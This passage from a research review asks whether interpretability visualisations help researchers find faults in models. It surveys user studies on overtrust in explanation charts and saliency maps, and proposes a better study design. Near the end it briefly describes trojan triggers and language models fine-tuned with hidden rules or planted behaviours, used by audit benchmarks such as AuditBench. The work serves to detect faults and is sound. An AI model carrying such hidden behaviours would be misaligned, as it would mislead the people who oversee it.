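The best-known evidence that researchers trust such displays too much comes from tools for tabular data, not transformers. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input feature, so users can plot and read each one. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

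The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average. The model therefore predicted a sudden jump in income at that age, which was clearly visible in the charts. Only 4 of the 11 data scientists questioned it, although one of the questions asked directly about age and income. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

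Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, which is a generous count because any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Most participants noticed that data from 1994 might be out of date and that 20 misclassified examples are too few for improving a model, but people don't need much help from a chart to notice either problem. The other four problems were faults planted in the data: wrong ages, one job category under three names, two features with the same information, and working hours in arbitrary groups. Participants noticed these in 11 of 44 chances, or 25%, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

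Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Those who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across both groups, about two thirds thought it was ready.

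Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis in the charts for single predictions, and only 1.9% could do so for each of the other two types of chart. Participants who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). Participants with more experience of machine learning were more reluctant to use the model.

If most practitioners can't explain what the axis of a simple chart measures, many users of a transformer tool's importance heatmap probably don't know what its colours measure. The T3-Vis heatmap of head importance, for example, is harder to interpret than a curve of income against age. T3-Vis also normalises its scores, so a strong colour doesn't have a fixed meaning.

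None of the 11 data scientists worked without a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts made them better or worse at finding faults. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a new test of the missing-values fault with crowd workers, some of whom saw only the model's predictions. Workers with SHAP or GAM charts consistently did better than those with predictions alone. Workers with LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, did not do as well as the SHAP and GAM groups. Charts can therefore help people find a fault, at least one that shows up as a spike. This is consistent with the finding of over-trust, because a tool can help people find more of the faults, but not all, and still leave them convinced that they have found everything.

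Saliency maps have done less well. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers, some of which had planted faults. Each person saw pictures, the model's predictions and saliency maps made with one of three gradient methods, then rated how ready the model was to be sold, from 1 to 5.

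| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The table gives the median ratings. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels, overwhelmingly because of its predictions rather than the maps. The maps matter more for a model that relies on the background, because its predictions can look fine. With the first two methods, participants rated this model lower than the sound one. With integrated gradients, which Li and colleagues used in the successor to T3-Vis, the two models had the same median rating. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected parts of the picture, yet some recommended the model anyway.

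In this case the maps did contain the relevant information. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed in a separate test, with birds and dogs on artificial backgrounds, that the maps emphasised the background. For wrong labels, however, every method tested produced much the same map of a picture whether the model had been trained with its correct label or a wrong one. A user looking for mislabelled examples would therefore have gained little by studying the maps more carefully.

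*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) used 12 trojans, planted triggers that make a model misbehave, to test whether tools help people find faults. In a preliminary evaluation, 16 saliency tools often failed to reveal the trojans even with access to data containing the triggers, which users usually wouldn't have in practice. Most tools, including T3-Vis, show how a model behaves on a chosen data set, so they won't show a fault that no example in the data triggers.

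### What a decisive test would need

The question for someone who trains transformers is whether a visual tool helps them find more faults, or find them sooner, than the scripts they already have. Answering it requires known faults, participants who do this work, a comparison without the tool, and a record of what people got right and how long they took. The studies of people trying to use or judge a model meet these requirements only in part:

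| Study | Planted faults | Participants | Comparison without the tool | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3-Vis | no | 20 NLP researchers | none | comments |
| Attention Flows | no | 3 NLP researchers, 7 crowd workers | none | comments |
| ConceptViz | no | 12 students | none | ratings |
| Medical highlights | no | 5 medical experts | plain text | ratings |
| Income data | yes | 11 data scientists | none | faults noticed |
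| Retest of missing values | yes | crowd workers | predictions only | success at finding the fault |
| Dog breeds | yes | 54 people | none | ratings |

The two user studies that scored people on finding faults both used tabular data. None of the studies tested whether researchers diagnose a transformer better with a visual tool than without one.

Researchers who plant a fault for a study must check that the model has learned it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of models with verified faults, created for example by adding an artificial rule to the training data. A researcher might add the word "also" to most of the positive film reviews. If the fine-tuned model classifies reviews equally well after the researcher swaps the word between positive and negative ones, it didn't learn the shortcut, and participants shouldn't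 lose points for failing to find it. The collection would also need models without faults, because otherwise participants could score well by calling every model faulty.

The comparison group should have a serious alternative, such as a notebook with loss curves, a table of which classes the model confuses, the examples with the highest loss, and a way to edit a text and rerun the model. The other group would get the same notebook plus the visual tool. Comparing the tool with nothing would mostly show that having information is better than having none. A third group could use the tool with a display from the wrong model, much as Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names. If this group did as well as the group with the correct display, what the display showed about the model would not explain the tool's benefit.

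Counting only the faults people find would favor a tool that also causes more false alarms. Suppose a researcher examines ten faulty and ten sound models. With the notebook, they find four of the faults and wrongly suspect one sound model, so 80% of their diagnoses are right. With the visual tool, they find six faults but wrongly suspect five sound models, so only about 55% are right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much work it takes to follow up a false lead. Asking people to rate their confidence in each diagnosis would show whether the tool makes them more accurate or only more certain.

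*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* also points out that earlier evaluations mostly ignored how quickly users find a fault. A visual tool may help experienced researchers most by saving time, since they might eventually find the fault without it. Measurements of that time should include preparing the data. A tool that saves ten minutes of searching but takes an hour to set up for each model is worthwhile only if people reuse the setup.

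Such a study would have to be larger than most of those above, but still feasible. If researchers diagnosed 40% of the faults with a notebook and 60% with the tool, the study would need about 97 independent diagnoses per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty-five researchers could provide 100 per condition by each examining four faulty models with the tool and four others without it. Diagnoses by the same person aren't independent, so the analysis would have to account for that, and examining the sound models would add to the work.

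The closest tests on language models use AI agents in place of human researchers. *Pando* (2026) fine-tunes models to follow a hidden decision rule, then asks agents to predict a model's decisions on new inputs. Every agent gets the same ten questions and answers, but some also get an interpretability method's output on those questions, so any advantage these agents have must come from that output. *AuditBench* (2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as an investigator that tries to identify a behaviour planted in a model. Its tools range from prompting techniques to methods that read or alter that model's hidden states.

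These tests include known faults and, in *Pando*, the right comparison, and agents can repeat them hundreds of times without tiring. They can help rule tools out, because if a capable agent gains nothing from a set of head scores, a person probably won't gain much from the same scores in colour. If the agent does benefit, it remains unclear whether a person could read the same information off a heatmap, since the agent gets it as text or numbers. Linked views and colour scales are meant to make that information readable to people.

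*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much a tool improves an agent's predictions, cautions that results can vary considerably depending on how researchers implanted a behaviour. It is also unclear whether results from implanted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

A user study could avoid this problem by using the 100 BERT models from McCoy and colleagues. Some of them relied on word overlap far more than others, a difference that nobody planted and that the standard test didn't reveal. The study could give researchers a model from each extreme, without the test that separates them, ask how the two differ, and compare their responses with the known answer.
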